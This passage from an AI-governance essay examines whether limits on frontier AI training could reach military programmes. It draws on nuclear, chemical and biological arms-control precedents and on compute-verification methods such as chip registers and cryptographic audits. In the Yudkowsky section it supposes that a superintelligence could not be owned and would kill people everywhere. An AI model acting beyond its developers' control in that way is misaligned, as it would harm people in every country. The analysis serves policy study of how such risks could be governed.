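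The IAEA's governing board was divided over the project in November 2021. According to Rauf (2023), a former IAEA official, the board missed a chance to set up a process for deciding how to safeguard naval fuel, or whether to close the "loop hole". By 2025, no state had taken material out of safeguards under the clause. Its drafters had left the hardest question, how to verify the exempt material, for the first state that used the clause to settle.

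Paragraph 14 applies only to states that have renounced nuclear weapons. The NPT lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep their weapons programmes without international inspection. A consolidation regime modelled on the NPT would therefore exempt the militaries of the countries most likely to make a critical attempt.

### Chemical weapons and managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has no exemption for military sites. Article I bans developing, making, keeping or using chemical weapons "under any circumstances". The ban depends on purpose, since many dangerous chemicals have ordinary uses. A toxic chemical is a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and military uses that do not rely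 on poisoning people. An army may keep toxic rocket fuel, and test gas masks with small amounts of nerve agent.

The Chemical Weapons Convention limits quantity as well as purpose. Each country may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous chemicals, such as sarin and VX, even for permitted purposes. Countries must also declare the main facility where they make these chemicals and open it to inspection.

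The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its inspectors worked at military depots for more than two decades while governments destroyed their stockpiles. The United States destroyed the last of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons in July 2023. This is a strong counterexample to premise 4, because negotiators wrote rules that covered military programmes, and armies let foreign inspectors in.

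Member states can also demand an inspection of any site in another member state, including a secret one. To make this acceptable to armies, the convention uses managed access, meaning inspection of a secret site under agreed limits, so that inspectors can check one fact without seeing the rest. The procedure has six main steps:

1. A member state names the site and explains why it suspects a breach. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to block the request, which takes a three-quarters majority.
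2. The OPCW tells the suspected state at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country.
3. Within 12 hours of their arrival, the state must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. Inspectors can watch the exits while the two sides settle the boundary of the inspection.
4. The state must give access within 108 hours of the inspectors' arrival, but negotiates how much they see. It may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit chemical tests to detecting banned substances, and let inspectors choose a few buildings at random instead of entering them all.
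5. If the state keeps inspectors away from something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it has nothing to do with the suspected breach.
6. The inspectors have up to 84 hours on the site, unless the state agrees to more, and then report the facts to the Executive Council.

Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are weak in practice because no government is known to have ever requested one. A state may fear a retaliatory request, or the embarrassment of finding nothing. The 1998 US law implementing the convention also weakened the inspection system by letting the president refuse an inspection that he judges may threaten national security.

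Inspection has not stopped all violations, and inspectors can count a declared stockpile much more easily than they can find a small undeclared one. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW investigators later blamed its air force for attacks in 2017 and 2018. In September 2017, the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Less than six months later, according to the British government, Russian agents used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury.

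### Biological weapons and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, also has no military exemption. It bans biological agents and toxins in types and quantities not justified by protective or other peaceful purposes. Unlike the chemical treaty, it created no inspectorate. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

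The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three depositaries, along with the United States and Britain, and it violated the treaty on a vast scale. Its military laboratories continued their weapons work, and a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, many of them on weapons research. Vaccine and pesticide work gave the facilities a plausible civilian purpose.

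In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been. Most had spent the day of 2 April in a narrow strip downwind of the facility, and animals had died along the same line farther away. The team estimated that less than a gram of spores could have caused the outbreak.

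President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. Western governments had learned the scale of the programme mainly from defectors, including Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director who fled in 1989. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in 1992 to visit one another's sites, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories to the other two, and the process stalled.

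Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. The first objection is partly right, because a laboratory can quickly destroy a culture and grow another from a tiny sample. But without inspections a government can break the ban with little risk that anyone will prove it, as the Soviet government did for nearly two decades.

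### How far the comparison with AI holds

These cases suggest four distinct arrangements. A rule's wording determines whether it covers the military, but its effect also depends on whether anyone has the authority and access to check compliance.

| Arrangement | Example | What an AI equivalent would be |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt, with no outside regulator | US weapons plants before 1988 | An agency trains a model and judges its safety alone |
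| Exempt, with a strict internal regulator | Naval Reactors | One technical office can stop any military training run |
| Covered, with inspection | Chemical Weapons Convention | Inspectors check limits on training at military sites |
| Covered on paper only | Biological Weapons Convention | A treaty limits military training but gives nobody a right to look |

US military AI is closest to the top row, since the Pentagon's existing checks mostly apply to weapons and their use, and none clearly has the power to stop a training run. The bottom row suggests that deleting the exemptions may not solve the problem, because the Soviet weapons programme was the kind of protected channel the argument describes, and no exemption created it.

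Three problems in these cases also apply to AI. Secrecy let the weapons plants postpone safety work for decades and let Soviet officials blame an outbreak on meat. Dual use means that the same work can serve civilian and military ends. An inspector at a data centre might find it hard to tell a permitted training run from a forbidden one, just as an inspector at a vaccine plant would find it hard to tell vaccine production from weapons work. An agency under pressure to field AI quickly also has the AEC's conflict of interest, and so the same reason to treat safety orders as distant goals.

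The comparison is weaker for inspections, because AI models are harder to count than nuclear material. A kilogram of uranium can only be in one place, so the IAEA can compare what a state declares with what it finds. A model's weights can be copied to a classified network while the original stays where it was, so an inventory would show nothing missing. Paragraph 14 obliges a state to report how much material it has taken out of safeguards, but a similar report on models would be very hard to verify.

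Copying a model is more like growing a biological culture, which can also multiply from almost nothing. But pre-training a frontier model is more like enriching uranium, because it needs so much equipment and power. Inspectors therefore have a better chance of finding a secret pre-training run than of finding an agency that makes an existing model more capable through post-training. Post-training could pass for ordinary computer use, as weapons research passed for vaccine work at Biopreparat.

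The purpose tests fail for a different reason. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a chemical's type and quantity must fit its owner's stated purpose. Fifty grams of nerve agent is consistent with testing gas masks, but fifty tonnes is not. A model's abilities, however, can go beyond the purpose it was trained for. An agency could sincerely train a model to analyse intercepted messages and end up with one that is also very good at breaking into computers, and an inspector who asked only about purpose would approve it.

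A critical attempt would be an accident. Like the operators of the SL-1 reactor, the people responsible would have no forbidden purpose, so reactor safety is a better guide than the weapons bans to what a rule should examine. The Chemical Weapons Convention's one-tonne limit is also a useful model because it applies whatever the purpose. A similar limit for AI could cap training compute, though it would miss much post-training.

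Military AI also differs in the possible scale of a failure. SL-1 killed three people, and its radiation stayed mostly inside the building. Sverdlovsk killed at least 66, and Fernald contaminated a valley. Governments survived these failures and could change the rules afterwards. Congress took 34 years after the 1954 act to give outside experts oversight of the weapons plants, and did so only after the damage had become public. If Yudkowsky is right about critical attempts, a regulator of military AI would have to be in place before the first serious accident.

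## Whether a consolidation regime could cover military work

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers armies, so governments have written at least one treaty of the kind that premise 4 rules out for AI. Several authors have proposed limits on AI development itself. Some proposals would bind governments directly, others would put the duties on companies, and a third approach would permit only one project, inside the government.

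### A moratorium with no exceptions

Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), an article for *TIME*, makes the simplest proposal. It responds to an open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and calls instead for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with "no exceptions, including for governments or militaries". Governments would shut down the large computing clusters, cap the compute that anyone may use for training, and lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient. They would also track all sales of GPUs, the chips that most developers use to train AI. The one exception Yudkowsky considered was for AI trained solely on problems in biology, and he would have dropped it if it complicated the policy.

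He argued that a superintelligence can have no true owner and would kill people in every country, including the one that built it. On that view, a military exemption would let an army build something that endangered its own country and that it could not use as a weapon. He also opposed an exemption on diplomatic grounds. If the United States adopted a moratorium first, China would need to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage, and exempting the Pentagon would suggest that it was.

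Yudkowsky was willing to enforce the moratorium by bombing a data centre in a country outside it, even at some risk of nuclear war. He proposed tracking chips and using intelligence, but did not otherwise explain how governments would check one another's military sites.

### What the MIRI draft requires of armies

Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty for this kind of moratorium. It permits no frontier projects until researchers know how to build such systems safely, so it is stricter than a consolidation regime, which would allow one. But both require the same means of finding and stopping prohibited projects, so the draft is a good test of premise 4.

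Article I of the draft requires each state not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so, which covers a defence ministry's laboratory as well as a company. Article II treats any unauthorised development above the draft's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a developer cannot avoid the ban by claiming another purpose.

Article IV sets the limits:

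- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to post-train an existing model.
- Anyone who plans a run above 10^22 FLOP must report it and get approval before starting.

These limits are low. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 500 times as much computation as the limit for new models allows. The separate limit on post-training matters most for armies, because the easiest way to get a military frontier model is to improve a company's model. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1 cost about a twentieth as much as pre-training the original model, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If a dollar bought the same amount of computation in both cases, the reinforcement learning used about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. An agency that repeated it on classified tasks would slightly exceed the post-training limit.

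An intelligence agency would find the approval process hardest to accept. Inspectors from the United States and China would have to be at the training site and agree in writing before the run began. Staff of a new international technical body would have supervised access to the training code and data, could ask for copies of the partly trained model, and could block the run if the state refused them the data. The commentary lists classified data among the secrets that these staff would have to protect.

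If the NSA wanted to train a model on intercepted messages, a Chinese official could therefore veto the run and an international technician could look at the messages. It is hard to imagine the agency agreeing. The NSA would probably keep each run below 10^22 FLOP, or use retrieval to give an existing model access to its files.

The technical body could make exceptions for work it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. The draft does not list military AI among them. A ministry could ask for an exception, but either the United States or China could veto it.

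Article V requires each state to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Within 120 days, the state must give the technical body a register of each cluster's location, chips and connections, and update it at least every 90 days. It must also get approval before moving AI chips. The definition includes every supercomputer, so the United States would have to declare El Capitan, its main machine for nuclear-weapons simulation.

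A register would show a rival where a ministry keeps its most valuable computers, and Article XII allows states to use force against forbidden AI work as a last resort. But states have shared equally sensitive information before. Under the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their declared strategic nuclear weapons.

Article VII requires continuous checks on how declared clusters use their chips. As a concession to militaries, checks at sites sensitive for national security may rely more on automated instruments and give foreign inspectors less access. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that militaries may want no monitoring at all, and that different treatment could make the agreement look unfair. They still insist that someone must confirm that no dangerous AI work is happening at these sites. If the technical body cannot get enough assurance,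 the owner must switch the chips off.

The possible methods include a remote switch that would let the treaty's Executive Council disable a cluster. The council's first members would be the United States and China. Under NSPM-11, US agencies must make sure that no adversary can disable a military AI system, so a president who signed this treaty and accepted the switch would have to change that policy.

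The draft is weakest on inspections of undeclared sites (Article X). A state that suspects cheating can request a challenge inspection, and if the council approves, the host must open the site within 24 hours, compared with 108 hours under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the council acts only by consensus, so the United States or China could block any inspection of its own bases, which no state can do alone under the chemical treaty.

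The draft therefore depends on other evidence for the two countries most likely to make a critical attempt. Scher and colleagues accept that governments may be unable to gather intelligence inside a rival's military facilities, and they rely partly on whistleblowers instead. Their text protects public officials who report violations, makes secrecy agreements unenforceable against them and directs states to offer them asylum. An NSA employee who reported a secret training run to the technical body would have the treaty's protection but could still face prosecution for disclosing classified information, unless Congress changed US law to match.

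### Plans that bind companies or chips

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a regime closer to the one for nuclear energy. Companies would have to notify their government of frontier training runs, protect their models from theft, report on their data centres and share the results of safety tests. Regulators could eventually refuse permission for a run. An international agency would set common standards and monitor compliance, and a chip agreement would stop exports of the most advanced chips to countries that did not meet the standards.

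The domestic duties in this scheme fall on companies, because Belfield thinks the cost of training will soon exclude almost everyone else. These duties would not cover a ministry that trained its own model unless legislators included it. The IAEA's statute requires it to ensure, so far as it can, that its assistance does not further any military purpose. Under Belfield's version of this mandate, the agency would instead ensure that nobody develops or deploys frontier AI in an unsafe or insecure way. That aim suits the problem of critical attempts better than a ban on military use, but it gives the agency no right to enter a military base.

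The chip agreement could restrict some militaries indirectly, since a country denied advanced chips by exporters would lose them for military use too. The agreement would have power over countries that import chips, but much less over the United States, which designs most of them. Belfield also thinks the international agency would more likely consist of US allies without China. His scheme would therefore constrain the American and Chinese militaries least.

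*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes hard caps on the compute used to train and run AI. Governments would put the caps into law and have manufacturers build them into AI chips, much as phone makers build security features into phones. A hardware cap has an advantage over a duty on companies because the chip works the same way whoever buys it. To avoid the cap, an army would need the manufacturer to make an uncapped version. A state that controls a chip manufacturer could order one, so other governments would have to monitor the factories.

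Aguirre would also cap the running of AI, which the MIRI draft mostly does not restrict. Scher and colleagues focus on training because controls on use would be more invasive. Their approach works only if governments agree on it before anyone has trained a model that is dangerous to run.

### A government project inside the exemption

A government could also consolidate frontier development by taking charge of it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in *The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Companies would still do much of the work, perhaps as defence contractors do for the Pentagon, while a core team of a few hundred researchers moved to a secure site.

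Under this plan, the national-security exemption would cover the main project instead of a separate one. The president already commands the military and the intelligence agencies, so he could order any secret programme to close or join the project, and no civilian regulator would need the power to enter a base. If each attempt carried an independent 10% risk, going from two attempts to one would reduce the total risk from 19% to 10%.

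Security is another advantage. A thief who steals a frontier model can use it for a further attempt. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company met even the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A company at the third level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not a foreign intelligence service. A government could vet staff and guard buildings as it does for nuclear weapons.

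Aschenbrenner also argued that a start-up should not control a technology with such military power, and that an elected government has a clear chain of command. If the project had a secure lead over China, it could slow down when its models became dangerous. The government could offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for agreeing not to build the technology themselves.

The objections are serious. A secret project would lose much of the outside scrutiny that helps expose mistakes, and most military checks on AI begin only when it is used, after the risky part of training. The same officials would be responsible both for winning the race and for deciding when it was too dangerous to continue, much as the Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both bomb production and safety.

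Forethought's main objection to a single Western project is that it would concentrate power, which applies to a government project too. Forethought is also unsure that a single project would be more secure, because it would be a more attractive target for spies.

A national project might also reduce racing between companies but worsen it between countries. China could see it as preparation for war and start, or speed up, its own project. Belfield compares private, national and allied projects, and ranks the national project best for security but worst for avoiding rivalry, keeping the peace and preventing misuse. He prefers a US-led partnership with allied governments and companies, loosely modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, because several decision-makers would have to agree. He ranks this option first on five of seven criteria and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgement.

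Belfield considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, so his partnership would probably leave at least two frontier projects. Aschenbrenner's plan probably would too, until China accepted a deal. A government project would therefore prevent a separate military programme only at home, and it would make the remaining project harder for outsiders to check. The example of Naval Reactors suggests that a secret programme can be careful if one strict office has authority over it. That office would have to be able to stop a training run against the wishes of the people trying to win.

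### How inspectors could check a secret cluster

A treaty that covered military clusters would need an answer to a narrow question, namely whether a cluster is training a model above the limit. Inspectors don't need to know what else the cluster does. They can begin with an estimate of its total compute:

total compute = number of chips × peak speed × average share of peak speed × running time.

Suppose a defence ministry runs 10,000 H100 chips for 30 days. Each can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers, a compact format that some developers use for training. Assume that the chips average half that speed. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so the total is

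10,000 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is 26 times the MIRI draft's limit for new models, but only about a twentieth of the estimate for Grok 4. The cluster would pass the limit after about 28 hours.

The table repeats the calculation for other clusters and gives the judgement of Scher and colleagues on how easily governments could find them.

| H100 chips | How easy to find | Time to 10^23 FLOP (post-training limit) | Time to 10^24 FLOP (limit for new models) |
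|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Hard | 73 days | 2 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 3 hours | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | Easy | 17 minutes | 3 hours |

Inspectors could clear a very small cluster of training a forbidden new model by counting its chips, without reading its data, because 16 chips would need about two years to train one. Counting gives less assurance about post-training, since the same 16 chips could reach the post-training limit in 73 days and the draft does not require their owner to declare them. A large cluster could break the limits within hours, so inspectors would also have to know what it was doing.

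Better algorithms would weaken these numbers. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP to train would take about 3.7 × 10^22 in three years, or 27 days on 16 chips. Their draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient training, including in government laboratories. Governments would struggle to verify compliance, since a few researchers with ordinary computers can make progress on algorithms.

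Chips are easiest to count at the factory. Most advanced AI chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, and two or three companies make most of the specialised memory they need. If governments recorded every new chip from production to installation, the record would include chips that went to a military. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start such a register. It would not include chips sold before monitoring began or made in a factory that a state had hidden. China is also building its own supply chain.

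Satellites and electricity records can help find large clusters. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, 10,000 H100s draw around 14 megawatts, and 100,000 draw ten times as much. A 14-megawatt load might not stand out at a large base that already uses a lot of power. These methods show that a site is big but give little evidence of what it computes.

Inspectors could examine the connections between the chips. With current methods, training a large model needs much faster connections than running one, because the chips must constantly exchange results. A ministry that only wanted to run finished models could agree to use slow cables, and inspectors could check the cables without seeing any data. Slow cables would be good evidence against a large pre-training run. They would be weaker evidence against reinforcement learning, which spends much of its compute running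 the model. New training methods might also need less communication, which would weaken the evidence.

Auditors could also query the chips themselves. Belfield describes a system in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late reply suggests that a chip may be busy with undeclared training, but the auditor learns nothing about the content of the work. A similar challenge can confirm roughly where a chip is. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second is less than 150 kilometres away.

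Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that reliable on-chip controls would take two to five years to develop, while weaker ones could be ready within months. A state that owns the chips has more time and skill for tampering than an ordinary customer, so Belfield suggests physical checks on randomly chosen chips or racks. If a ministry had altered 5% of its chips and inspectors examined 100 at random, they would have a 0.6% chance of missing every altered chip. If it had altered 1%, the chance would be 37%. Random checks therefore suit a rule about large runs, which need many chips at once.

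The most direct method is to have the operator declare what the cluster ran, then rerun a sample to see whether the results match. On a military cluster, this could expose secret data. The two sides could instead rerun the sample on a sealed computer that both had inspected and that reports only whether the results match.

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment that could test weapons plutonium inside a closed container and show only whether it met agreed criteria. The equipment worked in demonstrations, but the governments never put it into regular use. Each side had to trust that the other had not hidden something in the equipment, and the same would be true of a sealed computer.

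Inspectors may be able to do some of this work without entering a site. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union could watch the gates of former missile plants for thirteen years and weigh or scan vehicles, without going inside. That approach could track racks of chips entering and leaving a base, but it could not stop someone from carrying a model out on a storage drive.

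Together, these methods could probably give reasonable confidence that a known military cluster was not pre-training a frontier model. They would give much less confidence about post-training on a small cluster, and almost none about whether a model the military already had was dangerous to run.

### Whether governments would accept inspection

Governments may still refuse inspection. Soviet objections to on-site inspection blocked agreements for much of the Cold War, as Belfield notes, and early arms-control treaties relied on satellites and other national intelligence instead. The United States has also resisted inspection under the chemical and biological treaties. An AI treaty would require access to systems that hold intelligence and military plans, while governments still hoped to gain an advantage from those systems.

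Smaller powers would have an additional reason to refuse to join. The technical body in the MIRI draft would pass everything it learned to the US and Chinese governments. France, for example, would have to declare its military clusters to those two governments, each of which could veto inspections of its own clusters. The NPT has lasted despite a similar inequality, but France was one of the countries it favoured.

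A regime that exempted militaries might not last. If only civilian projects faced limits, a government could move a company's researchers and chips to a base and continue the same work. Other governments could not tell whether the work had stopped. Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips, even under rules that covered both states. An exemption would make that suspicion reasonable, because hidden work would then be legal.

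Arms control supports both sides of this argument. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because governments could not detect them reliably. The treaty survived, which shows that states can tolerate a gap. But the United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and carried out hundreds more. States could tolerate this because one more underground test did not threaten everyone. If a critical attempt could kill people everywhere, a treaty that moved the attempts to military bases would fail.

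Whether leaders would give up an exemption depends heavily on how much risk they see. A leader who thinks a military project has a 90% chance of disaster has no reason to want an exemption for her own and a strong reason to want her rivals inspected. If she thinks the chance is 5% and success would bring a decisive advantage, she may want every project inspected except her own. This is a problem for consolidation, because the low or moderate risks that best justify a single project also give governments the most reason to pursue their own military projects.

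Governments could start with less demanding steps. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, suggested a conditional promise to pause once enough governments and laboratories had agreed to do the same. This would suit militaries, since none would have to stop alone. Scher and colleagues suggest that states declare clusters in stages, beginning with those above 100,000 chips. Other governments probably know about those sites already, so a military would reveal little by declaring one. But a staged process gives a state more time to hide smaller sites.

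### What "cannot reach" means

A consolidation regime could legally cover military work. A state can bind its own army by treaty, as 193 states have done for chemical weapons. Congress could bind the Pentagon by statute, and the EU's member states could join an AI treaty themselves. The claim that a regime "cannot reach" military work is accurate only about current law, which gives neither the European Commission nor any US state the power to inspect a military training run.

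A state could probably verify limits on large pre-training runs at military sites if it had agreed access. Small clusters, post-training and the use of existing models are much harder to check. This problem is not specific to the exemption, since they would also be hard to check at a company determined to hide them, but military secrecy makes it worse by restricting inspectors' access and discouraging witnesses.

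The main obstacle is political. No government appears to have offered its military clusters for this kind of inspection, and current US policy points the other way. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement does not exist yet. Premise 4 is therefore false if it means nobody could design such a regime, but it fairly describes what governments will accept in late 2026.

Delay could add a technical obstacle to the political one. Rules adopted now could focus on large clusters and training runs, which governments have some chance of detecting. If armies first acquire models that are dangerous to run, inspectors would have to find copies of those models and check what each one was doing. Compliance would be much harder to verify, and armies would have much more to lose by agreeing.
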